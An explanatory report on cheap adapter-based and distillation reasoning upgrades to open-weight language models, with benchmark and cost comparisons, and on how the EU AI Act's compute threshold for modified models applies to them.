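# Cheap adapter-based reasoning upgrades and the regulation of modified open models

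## What is a reasoning upgrade, and why do rules count computation?

A reasoning upgrade is extra training that makes an existing language model work through a problem at length before it answers, so that it solves more hard problems. This training can be very cheap when it starts from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Open-weight models also fall under laws that classify AI models by the amount of computation used to train them, mainly the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who changes another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the change used more than a third of the original's training computation, though this threshold is only indicative. Whether measuring computation can detect a cheap gain in ability depends on how the upgrades work and on what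 is counted.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and open weights

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Its developer sets most of their values in pretraining. The model receives a vast amount of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position it produces a probability for every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the token that came next would have had a higher probability. This reduces the model's prediction error, called the loss. Pretraining usually takes most of the computation that goes into a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's science service, reports that Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters.

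Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, called the base model, on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model because its pretrained weights can be downloaded. They pay only for the extra training and don't have to tell the original developer.

A reasoning model differs from an ordinary chat model mostly in what it does at answer time. Given a competition mathematics problem, an ordinary model tends to start its answer almost immediately. A reasoning model first writes a long passage in which it tries an approach, checks intermediate results and perhaps starts again. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so the passage serves as scratch paper. This requires extra computation on every question. Writing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters uses about 60 billion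 operations for a 20-token answer and about 9 trillion for a 3,000-token solution. Whoever runs the model supplies this computation, and it is not included in the training total.

### Two routes to an upgrade

Developers teach this behaviour in two main ways. Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) describe both in *Tina*, a University of Southern California project whose best run improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning for about $9.

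One route is supervised training on reasoning traces, which are written step-by-step solutions, often produced by a stronger model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The base model reads the problem and the solution so far, then assigns a probability to the next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token in the trace more likely. This is the same process as pretraining, but on a tiny, hand-picked text. According to the *Tina* paper, the s1 project used only about a thousand such examples to improve a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The method needs good traces, which can be expensive to obtain, and Wang and colleagues warn that the model may learn only a shallow imitation of the teacher's style.

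The other route is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. It requires problems with known answers but no written solutions. The model attempts each problem several times, the program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Wang and colleagues used a method called GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, with four attempts per problem. Suppose one of the four is right and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The group's average is 0.25, so the right attempt is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. These differences, once rescaled, determine how strongly the update favours or discourages each attempt. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the correctness reward on that problem.

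Reinforcement learning lets the model find solution paths that no teacher wrote down. It also takes more computation per problem, because the model has to write all its attempts before it can learn from any of them. Reinforcement learning is easy to combine with training on a teacher's outputs. *Tina*, for example, applied cheap reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already trained on the outputs of its R1 reasoning model.

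### Adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter, so each upgraded version is a file as large as the base model. An adapter is a small set of added parameters that the developer trains while the base model's parameters stay fixed, so each upgrade needs only a small new file. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in *LoRA* (2021).

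Most of a language model's parameters sit in weight matrices, rectangular grids of numbers by which the model multiplies its internal signals. LoRA leaves the original matrix W0 alone and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

W = W0 + BA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and the person training the adapter picks it, usually somewhere between 4 and 64. B starts out filled with zeros, so at the first step the correction is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model. Training then changes only A and B. (In practice a fixed constant also scales the product.)

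The saving comes from the shape. A full matrix has inputs times outputs parameters, while the LoRA correction, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, has only the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a typical size, the two counts are:

- full matrix: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters
- LoRA at rank 16: 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters

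The adapter is 128 times smaller than the original matrix. BA can change the matrix in only 16 independent directions, while full fine-tuning can use all 4,096. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a pretrained model to a task seldom needs more than a few directions, and their experiments supported this for the tasks of the time. On eight language-understanding tests, the model RoBERTa averaged 87.2 with 0.3 million trained LoRA parameters and 86.4 with all 125 million retrained. Those tests involved short texts and no long chains of reasoning, so the results don't show whether an adapter is enough for a reasoning upgrade.

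Adapters are also small enough to share easily. Hu and colleagues calculated that for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, a rank-4 adapter on two kinds of matrix takes up 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the model. Storing one copy of the model and a hundred adapters would take about 354 gigabytes instead of the 35 terabytes needed for a hundred full copies. Large collections of adapters are now public on sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai, as *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes.

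Whoever runs the model can use such a file in two ways. They can keep the adapter separate, loading it when they want the model to reason at length and removing it to return to the base model. Wang and colleagues count this among the advantages of LoRA for reasoning. They can also compute W0 + BA once and store the result. The merged model has the same size, layout and speed as the base model, and its format doesn't show that an adapter was used, although anyone who has the base model can subtract its weights from the merged model's to recover the change.

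### Counting operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run, whereas a chip's speed is the number it performs per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (the 2025 study for the Commission has the same main title), Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs at most 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

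For pretraining, the usual estimate needs only two quantities:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. About two of them, a multiplication and an addition, come from processing the token, and about four come from working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that predict model performance from the scale of training, still uses the same factor. The formula leaves out some of the computation that grows with the length of the texts. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a gap too small to matter for thresholds set in powers of ten. In models that activate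 only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

Anyone without the parameter and token counts can estimate computation from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed achieved. That share is typically 20 to 60 per cent in language-model training. Across 23 models for which developers had published enough detail, the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

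Training an adapter with 128 times fewer parameters reduces the number of operations by at most about a third, because every token still has to pass forwards and backwards through the whole base model. Erben and colleagues explain that a frozen parameter takes four operations per token instead of six, since the only step skipped is calculating how to change that parameter. Hu and colleagues measured a training speedup of roughly a quarter on GPT-3. Adapters save much more memory and storage, which is why a modest machine can train them. When an adapter run uses very few FLOP, this is mainly because the base model is small and the run processes few tokens.

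### Why lawmakers chose compute

According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, the AI Act was originally designed to regulate AI systems by their use, but the arrival of ChatGPT during the negotiations led lawmakers to add separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Lawmakers then needed a way to tell which models were powerful. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text, calls the computation used in training "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" (AI Act Service Desk). Under *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be among the most capable, which brings extra duties to manage systemic risk (AI Act Service Desk, July 2026 version). The European Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose.

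The strongest reason for counting computation is that, across large pretraining runs, more computation has been associated with lower loss, and lower loss has tended to go with better performance on practical tasks. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart by the research group Epoch AI in which 231 language models follow this pattern. Without this correlation, the other advantages of counting computation would matter little. Heim and Koessler call the correlation the most important feature of training compute and perhaps the most disputed.

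Timing matters nearly as much, because training compute can be estimated from a developer's plans, while a benchmark score requires a finished model and a user count requires a released one. Erben and colleagues estimate that a company would know it was going to pass a threshold one to three weeks before the final pretraining run began. Training compute is also a single number that is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can help confirm it without seeing the model or its data. It is harder to game than a benchmark score, since a developer could deliberately lower a score without harming the product much, but using less computation for a given design and training method produces a weaker model.

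Another argument for compute thresholds is fairness to small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26, using optimistic 2024 prices and excluding staff costs. A threshold at that level leaves university groups and start-ups alone. Heim and Koessler would use it only as a first filter. Crossing it would trigger notification and testing, and the test results would determine which safeguards a model needs.

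Specialists disagreed over whether to count fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining. They argued that the evidence for the correlation between compute and capability came from pretraining, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total, and that measuring again after each of countless small modifications would be impractical. The recital, however, lists fine-tuning and synthetic data generation alongside pretraining. By 2025 Heim was recommending, in the study he co-wrote with Erben, that regulators include by default all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters. Training practice had changed by then, and the study cites an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of R1's compute after pretraining. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published the study in October 2025 and says that its experts'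 work informed the Commission's guidelines. Compute is known to track capability most closely in pretraining and less closely afterwards, when a modest amount of further training can greatly improve a particular ability, such as reasoning.

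## How much reasoning can a few dollars add to an open model?

A few dollars can modestly improve the reasoning of a small model that already reasons. A few tens of dollars can turn a strong chat model with 32 billion parameters into a good solver of competition mathematics problems. Small chat models are harder to upgrade, and the most convincing upgrade probably cost thousands of dollars. These figures come from four projects published in 2025 and 2026, whose headline scores depend heavily on the starting model and on how often the researchers repeated their tests.

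### Tina: $9 for a model that already reasoned

Wang and colleagues investigated how small a budget could still improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and trained a LoRA adapter of rank 32. For their best run, they took about 7,000 problems and most of the settings from Open-RS, an earlier project that had trained all the parameters of the same model. Each training step used eight problems. They rewarded correct answers and, at half the weight, reasoning set out in the required format. They capped each attempt at 3,584 tokens, which limited the computation per step.

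One pass through the 7,000 problems took 875 steps. Every 50 steps the researchers saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, and tested it on six benchmarks. The checkpoint from step 450 had the best average score. They trained and tested on two Nvidia L40S chips, which rented for about $1 an hour each in April 2025. Training up to step 450 cost $8, and testing that checkpoint cost another $1.

Most of the benchmarks test mathematics. AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, and AMC is another American school contest. MATH500 has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty. GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level, and Minerva has quantitative problems at roughly undergraduate level. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, and its last column is calculated from those percentages.

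| Benchmark | Problems | Starting model | Tina, step 450 | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 23.33 | 43.33 | 6 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.67 | 26.67 | 3 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 62.50 | 77.50 | 6 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 82.60 | 87.00 | 22 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 31.82 | 36.36 | 9 |
| Minerva | 272 | 30.15 | 32.72 | 7 |
| Average (or total) | 1,070 | 41.18 | 50.60 | 53 |

The average score rose by 9.4 points, or about 23 per cent of its starting value, hence the claim of a gain above 20 per cent. But the average weights each benchmark equally, so one AIME problem counts almost 17 times as much as one MATH500 problem. The three contests have only 100 problems in total but account for 7.5 of the 9.4 points. If all 1,070 problems count equally, the model's score rose from 55.6 to 60.6 per cent.

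### What the $9 leaves out

The headline scores come from running each benchmark once. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same model can solve seven AIME problems on one run and ten on the next. For the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues ran the three contests ten times and averaged the results. The untrained starting model then scored 29.0 on AIME 2024 instead of 23.3. They also re-tested one Tina model, trained on problems from the DeepScaleR project, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 43.3 to 37.0, which reduced its gain over the starting model from 20 points to 8. Over the six benchmarks, its lead shrank from 7.2 points to 3.2.

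Wang and colleagues estimate the variation at around 2 per cent on average and consider their conclusions unaffected. The repeated tests, which add a seventh benchmark, support the claim that a cheap adapter can match full training, as this Tina model averaged 48.27 and the fully trained DeepScaleR model 48.36. The size of the gain is less certain, because chance had lowered the starting model's score in its single run and raised the Tina model's. Wang and colleagues did not re-test their best model, the one behind the $9 figure.

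The researchers also chose that model's checkpoint by its score on the same six benchmarks they then reported. The highest average among the run's 17 checkpoints was 50.60 at step 450, but the average was 43.58 at step 400 and 43.05, the lowest of all, at step 500. The model probably did not learn that much in 50 steps and lose it all in the next 50, and the highest of 17 noisy scores is usually partly luck. The mean of all 17 is 46.0, which is 4.8 points above the starting model's single-run average but only about 1.5 points above its average with the contests repeated. A gain of a few points is a safer estimate than 9.4.

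The bill is also longer than $9:

- The full run of 875 steps cost $14 in training.
- Testing all its checkpoints, without which nobody could have known that step 450 was the best, cost another $17, for a total of $31.
- All the experiments in the paper cost $526 in the April 2025 version and $798 in the conference version, which has more of them.

Someone who copies the recipe can skip most of this. It may take more than one try to find a good setting for a different model, although Wang and colleagues did little tuning.

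Wang and colleagues list both 14 hours and $14 for the full run. With two chips at $1 an hour each, these figures agree only if the 14 hours are chip-hours. If they are elapsed hours, the run cost $28, and training to step 450 cost about $14. The difference matters little because both totals are tiny.

The estimated 260-fold saving in the paper's summary applies only against DeepScaleR, the most expensive model in the comparison, which cost $3,629 to train. The saving is threefold against Open-RS, which cost $42 and was trained on the same problems as the best Tina model.

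The starting point matters most for regulation. Wang and colleagues chose a model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 because they expected it to reason better than a generic model of its size, and they wanted to measure what reinforcement learning adds to a competent baseline. The $9 therefore paid only for the last improvement, after DeepSeek had paid for the distillation and Alibaba for the pretraining. Judging what a cheap upgrade does to a model that doesn't reason at length requires runs that started from ordinary chat models.

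### Teaching a chat model from written solutions

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), from Stanford, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, fine-tuned all the parameters of the chat model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, or from 8 to 15 of the 30 problems. Its score also rose from 84.0 to 92.6 per cent on MATH500 and from 49.0 to 56.6 per cent on GPQA.

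Most of the work went into choosing the 1,000 questions. The researchers collected 59,029 questions and used Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model to write a reasoning trace for each. They removed any question that the starting model or a smaller sibling could already answer, because it was probably too easy. From the rest they drew questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces. Training on a random 1,000 from the same pool gave an AIME score of only 36.7. Correctness mattered less. By the researchers' own grading, only 53.6 per cent of the chosen traces were correct, and they kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

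The researchers got some of the gain without any training. When the model was about to end its reasoning, their software blocked the end-of-thinking marker and added the word "Wait", and the model went on to check its work. They call this budget forcing, and they also use it in reverse to cut reasoning short. Adding "Wait" raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest from 50.0 to 56.7, or two more problems, and its score on GPQA, a science benchmark, to 59.6. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early commercial reasoning model, scored lower on AIME (44.6) but much higher on GPQA (73.3).

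At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for an H100, the training cost about $21, excluding the cost of writing and grading the 59,029 traces. But the researchers published their data, so others can download the 1,000 traces and pay only for the training.

Muennighoff and colleagues retrained every parameter. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether an adapter would do as well. They trained the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, and kept only traces that ended in a correct answer. With a rank-64 adapter and 7,000 traces, the model went from 16.7% to 40.0% on AIME 2024 (5 problems to 12) and from 48.9% to 56.6% on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming test. Full training on the same traces gave 33.3% and 57.5%.

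With 17,000 traces, the adapter did worse on AIME 2024, solving 10 problems, and better on AMC 2023, solving 36 out of 40 instead of 31. Differences this small and inconsistent look like noise, so the adapter was probably about as good as full training at 32 billion parameters. That answers, for one model size, the question older LoRA experiments on short texts had left open. The paper's best-known result, 56.7 percent on AIME 2024, came from full training on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek's R1.

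Before any further training, the same model scored 26.7 on AIME 2024 in the s1 tests and 16.7 in those of Li and colleagues, a difference of three problems. Some of the gaps that people cite to rank these projects are about that large, so gains from different papers are only roughly comparable.

Li and colleagues also found that training made the answers much longer. On AIME 2024, the starting model wrote 825 tokens per problem on average, and a version trained on about 4,600 long traces wrote 15,902, or 19 times as many. Scores on a multilingual test of school mathematics fell from 42.3 to between 30 and 39, depending on the training run, while scores on general knowledge mostly held or rose.

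The method also doesn't work equally well on every model. Li and colleagues fully trained eight starting models on the R1 traces, and seven improved noticeably. Models that sometimes found the answer in a handful of tries gained much more than those that rarely did. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, scored below 10 per cent on a benchmark of olympiad problems even with eight tries at each, and training on long traces barely improved its score.

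### Smaller chat models need longer training

Both trace projects got their best-known results with a 32-billion-parameter model, which is too large for a phone. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026) used tools from the chip company Qualcomm to try adapters on the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter chat models of the same Qwen2.5 family. They trained on OpenThoughts3, a public collection of 1.2 million reasoning traces written by a QwQ model, and went through it five times, whereas s1 used 1,000 traces. They also ran the AIME tests ten times each, which makes their scores steadier.

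On a 7-billion-parameter model, a rank-128 adapter has about 4 per cent as many trainable parameters as the full model. Training it raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 10 to 56 per cent and on MATH500 from 76 to 93 per cent. Full training on the same traces reached 61 and 95 per cent, so the adapter recovered most of the gain on both tests. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, where the adapter reached 38 per cent and full training reached 54.

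At 3 billion parameters, the adapter raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 9 to 18 per cent, while full training raised it to 51. Bondarenko and colleagues suspect that the adapter's capacity, or the details of its training, matters more in small models. Tina's adapter did help a model half that size, but DeepSeek's distillation had already brought that model to 29 per cent on AIME 2024 in repeated tests. The training method may also matter, since Tina's adapter learned from rewards and the 3-billion-parameter model's adapter learned from traces.

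Bondarenko and colleagues also ran many short trials to choose their settings, and the results show what a small budget does for models of this size. Each trial made one pass over 50,000 traces, 1/120 of what the main run processed. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 10 to about 17, but its average over five mathematics and science benchmarks stayed at 40 per cent. The 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 29 to about 24 per cent. A short run may disturb a small model's old way of answering before the new way starts to help. The 50,000 traces did less for these models than 1,000 or 7,000 did for the 32-billion-parameter model.

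The long training run also lowered the upgraded 7-billion-parameter model's scores on HumanEval, from 83 to 60, and MBPP, from 80 to 57. Both tests ask for short Python programs with no room for reasoning first. The phone can avoid this loss by switching the adapter off. Bondarenko and colleagues added a very small classifier, trained on about 2,000 prompts, that turns the adapter on only when a question seems to need reasoning. Simple questions go to the unchanged chat model, which answers quickly.

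### The runs side by side

Only Tina comes with a dollar figure for each run, so the other costs in the table below are estimates. They scale s1's 7 H100-hours per 1,000 traces on a 32-billion-parameter model in proportion to the number of traces and the size of the model, at an assumed $3 an hour. One check is available from Sky-T1, the model Li and colleagues wrote about. Wang and colleagues list its announcement as "Train your own o1 preview model within $450", and the scaling rule gives about $360 for its 17,000 training traces. The rule ignores differences in trace length and in the number of passes through the data, so an estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

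| Run | Starting model | Method | Training data | Training cost | AIME 2024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tina, Wang and colleagues | 1.5B, already distilled for reasoning | Adapter, reinforcement learning | 7,000 problems with answers | $8 to the best checkpoint, $14 for the full run | 23 → 43 (single runs) |
| s1, Muennighoff and colleagues | 32B chat model | All parameters, traces | 1,000 traces | 7 H100-hours, about $21 | 27 → 50, or 57 with forced extra thinking |
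| Li and colleagues | 32B chat model | Adapter, traces | 7,000 traces | about $150 | 17 → 40 |
| Li and colleagues | 32B chat model | All parameters, traces | 17,000 traces | about $360 | 17 → 57 |
| Bondarenko and colleagues, short trials | 7B chat model | Adapter, traces | 50,000 traces, once | about $230 | 10 → 17 |
| Bondarenko and colleagues | 7B chat model | Adapter, traces | 1.2 million traces, five times | about $5,000 | 10 → 56 |
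| Bondarenko and colleagues | 3B chat model | Adapter, traces | 1.2 million traces, five times | about $2,000 | 9 → 18 |

The gains in the table don't rise consistently with cost. The cheapest run on a chat model roughly doubled its AIME score for about $21, while about $2,000 raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score by nine points. The size and ability of the starting model seem to explain more of the difference than cost does, but this is an impression, not a measured relationship, because there are few runs and the methods and tests differ between projects. AIME 2024 also has so few problems that each is worth 3.3 points. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared two of their own models on it, the gap was one problem, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

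None of these costs covers the teacher or the pretraining of the base model. Even the one reinforcement-learning run in the table began with a model that had already learned from a teacher. Such upgrades are cheap because other people have released a capable base model and, in most cases, a large set of good traces.

### Open models that already reason

How much an upgrade matters depends on what else people can download. In early 2025 the obvious comparison was with the distilled models that DeepSeek released alongside R1. Muennighoff and colleagues compared s1 with the 32-billion-parameter version, which DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples. On AIME 2024 that model scored 72.6, and s1 scored 56.7 with forced extra thinking. The full R1, a much larger model, scored 79.8. On MATH500 and GPQA, s1 and the distilled model were within three points of each other. So $21 of training came close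 to matching a professional release on two tests but fell well short on the hardest mathematics.

Bondarenko and colleagues tested DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model under their own protocol, and it scored 55 on AIME 2024, against 56 for their adapter on a chat model of the same size. DeepSeek's model scored higher on GPQA (49 against 43) and competitive programming (59 against 54). An adapter costing perhaps $5,000 can therefore give a chat model most of the performance of one that DeepSeek released for free about a year earlier.

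By 2026, many people who want a small reasoning model can use an existing one instead of making their own. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes EXAONE-4.0, a model from the South Korean company LG that is trained on ordinary chat and step-by-step reasoning together, as two modes. It comes in versions with 32 billion and 1.2 billion parameters, and the smaller one is smaller than Tina's model. For someone choosing a model today, the useful measure of a cheap upgrade is its lead over models like these, which is bound to be smaller than its lead over the chat model it started from.

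Further training can also make a reasoning model worse in some respects. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports experiments that used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3.5-4B, a recent small model from Alibaba with a thinking mode, to answer within a fixed allowance of tokens, for example 4,000. The model learned to compress its reasoning and did better within the allowance, but it gained less from extra thinking time than before, and forcing it to think longer did not restore that gain.

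They also tried the untrained model with a simple rule at answer time. If it reached 4,000 tokens without an answer, their software ended its thinking and made it give one. This added 8.9 points on AIME, 14.5 on a programming test and 56.2 on GPQA, because a model that runs out of tokens while still thinking otherwise gives no answer. The rule used no training computation, and its GPQA gain is larger than that of any training run in the table above, though it is measured against a model under a tight token limit.

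## When does EU law treat a modified model as a new one?

The EU AI Act doesn't specify how much someone must change a general-purpose model before the law treats the result as a new one. Under non-binding guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's legal duties only if the change is significant, which is judged mainly by the computation used to make it. The Commission has explained this rule in two slightly inconsistent ways, so it is unclear whether a change that uses little computation but adds a lot of ability could also count as significant.

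### Modified systems and modified models

Article 3(23) of the Act defines "substantial modification" for AI systems, not for the models inside them. A system is a complete product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The definition matters mainly for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in employment, education and law enforcement. Before selling such a system, its provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. A later change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission explains in its AI Act Service Desk FAQ that a substantial modification can require a new conformity assessment. The definition does not depend on how much computation the change used.

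The Act has no equivalent definition for general-purpose models. Recital 97 states that such models may be modified or fine-tuned "into new models", and recital 109 that a modifier's duties should cover only the modification. Recitals explain the Act's articles but don't create duties, and neither of these indicates how large a change has to be to produce a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide a test for this.

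The rules for systems and for models can both apply to the same project. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model and builds it into software that screens job applicants. The software can be a high-risk system even if the fine-tuning cost little. The company also takes on duties for the model if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for employment software until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models already apply.

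### The Commission's test

Under the Act, a model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under the Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider only when the modification significantly changes the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". This rule draws on the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes meant to alter its performance, purpose or type.

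The Commission then gives an "indicative criterion" for when this has happened:

training compute of the modification > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

For ordinary general-purpose models, the guidelines define training compute as the operations that contribute directly to updating the parameters.

A modifier may not know how much computation went into the original model. If the developer has not disclosed the figure and the modifier cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed number:

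- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25, if the original is a systemic-risk model
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23, if it is any other general-purpose model

These fixed numbers are usually stricter than the relative test because they are based on the smallest amount of computation that normally puts a model in its class. Training an ordinary general-purpose model may take from about 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, so a third of the true figure can be up to a hundred times the fallback. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is about 1.3 × 10^25, or four times the fallback for systemic-risk models. A modifier therefore has good reason to estimate the original model's training computation. For an open-weight model, this requires only the number of parameters, which is public, and the number of training tokens, which the developer may have published. The Commission accepts estimates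 that the provider believes to be accurate within 30 per cent.

All of this applies only when someone other than the original developer modifies the model. The Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the start of its large pretraining run as part of the same model. It explains in its Service Desk FAQ that it is hard to define which changes matter, and that a single rule for all versions from the same pretraining run gives developers legal certainty. If Alibaba improved the reasoning of one of its own Qwen models, it would have to extend whatever duties it already had to the new version. If a university group made the same change using the same data, it would have no duties as a provider unless it met the Commission's test.

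The Commission looks at factors such as who controls the weights to decide whether the original developer or an outsider has modified a model. This is easy for a downloaded model, because the person who downloaded it has the weights. It is harder when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service and never holds the weights.

The guidelines' section on modifiers doesn't explain how to treat successive modifications. Tina, for example, was built on a model that Alibaba had pretrained and DeepSeek had then modified by distillation. If each modification counts separately against the original model's training compute, three groups could each use 30 per cent of that amount without any of them becoming a provider, even though together they would have used 90 per cent.

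### Why a third of the original's compute?

The Commission chose a relative threshold over a fixed one to treat models of all sizes equally. It argues that training a large model on a given set of examples takes more computation than training a small one on them, so people who modify large models would reach a fixed threshold much sooner.

The formula for training compute makes the reasoning easier to follow. If a model has N parameters, its developer trained it on T tokens, and a modifier trains all its parameters on a further t tokens, then:

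(6 × N × t) / (6 × N × T) = t / T

The number of parameters cancels out of the ratio, so a modification meets the one-third criterion if it processes more than 33 per cent as many tokens as the original training did. Llama 3.1 405B's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens, so a modifier would have to process more than 5 trillion. An adapter run would need even more, since it uses fewer operations per token. The ratio doesn't reflect what the tokens teach the model, so a trillion tokens of ordinary web text count the same as a trillion tokens of carefully chosen reasoning traces.

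Because model size cancels out, the relative criterion treats a large and a small model equally, but only if both were pretrained on the same amount of text. Modifiers of a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens can train it on 15 times as much text before crossing the threshold as modifiers of a model pretrained on 1 trillion, even if the two models are the same size. The most capable models have usually been trained on the most text, so the criterion allows them the largest modifications in absolute terms.

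The European Commission gives three reasons for attaching duties to modifications above the threshold. It expects that much training to change the model's properties significantly, and regulators and companies building on the model may need to know about the changes. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of data, which matters for copyright and for the public summary of training content. And if the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission doubts that its developer could have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk.

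The reason about data is the most convincing, since computation is closely tied to the amount of data processed, and a run on 1,000 examples raises few copyright questions compared with one on trillions of tokens. The reason about capabilities is an expectation, and the section on modifiers gives no experimental evidence for it. Even if the expectation is correct, it supports treating a very large modification as significant but does not justify assuming that a small one is insignificant.

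The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as "primarily forward-looking", and says it may change its approach as technology and the market evolve. It expects more modifiers to meet the criterion as they use more computation. That may prove right for companies that adapt large models for their own products. But cheap reasoning upgrades improve by choosing training examples more carefully and starting from stronger open models, and neither brings a modifier closer to meeting the criterion.

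### The stricter draft

The Commission consulted on draft guidelines from 22 April to 22 May 2025. The draft put a third of the original model's training compute at roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. That implies a threshold of about 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models, a tenth of the final figure. The Commission explains in the final guidelines that it raised the threshold because several of its examples of models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP came from university groups and non-profit researchers. It considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover.

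The final version is also more lenient in other ways. Under the draft, a developer that changed its own model using more than a third of the original compute would have created a distinct model. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft with the final text, notes that the final criterion applies only to downstream actors, and that their obligations cover only the modification.

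The tenfold increase affects the fallback but not the relative test, which doesn't depend on where general-purpose status begins. If an ordinary model's training compute is unknown, its modifier now becomes a provider at about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, up from about 3 × 10^21 in the draft. If the modifier can estimate the original's compute, the threshold is a third of that estimate under either version.

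### Could a cheap change still count?

The guidelines can support the view that a modification using little compute sometimes makes the modifier a provider. The test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk has changed significantly. The European Commission calls the compute threshold only an "indicative criterion" for this, both in the guidelines and in its Service Desk FAQ, and says each case needs its own assessment. The Blue Guide describes a new product as one that has undergone important changes meant to alter its original performance. This fits a reasoning upgrade well, since its purpose is to improve performance.

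The guidelines' treatment of general-purpose status strengthens this view. The Commission also uses a compute figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign of that status, but explains that some models above it are too narrow to count as general-purpose, such as those that only transcribe speech, and that exceptionally versatile models below it do count. If the same logic applies to modifications, someone who makes a powerful upgrade with little compute could become the provider of a new model.

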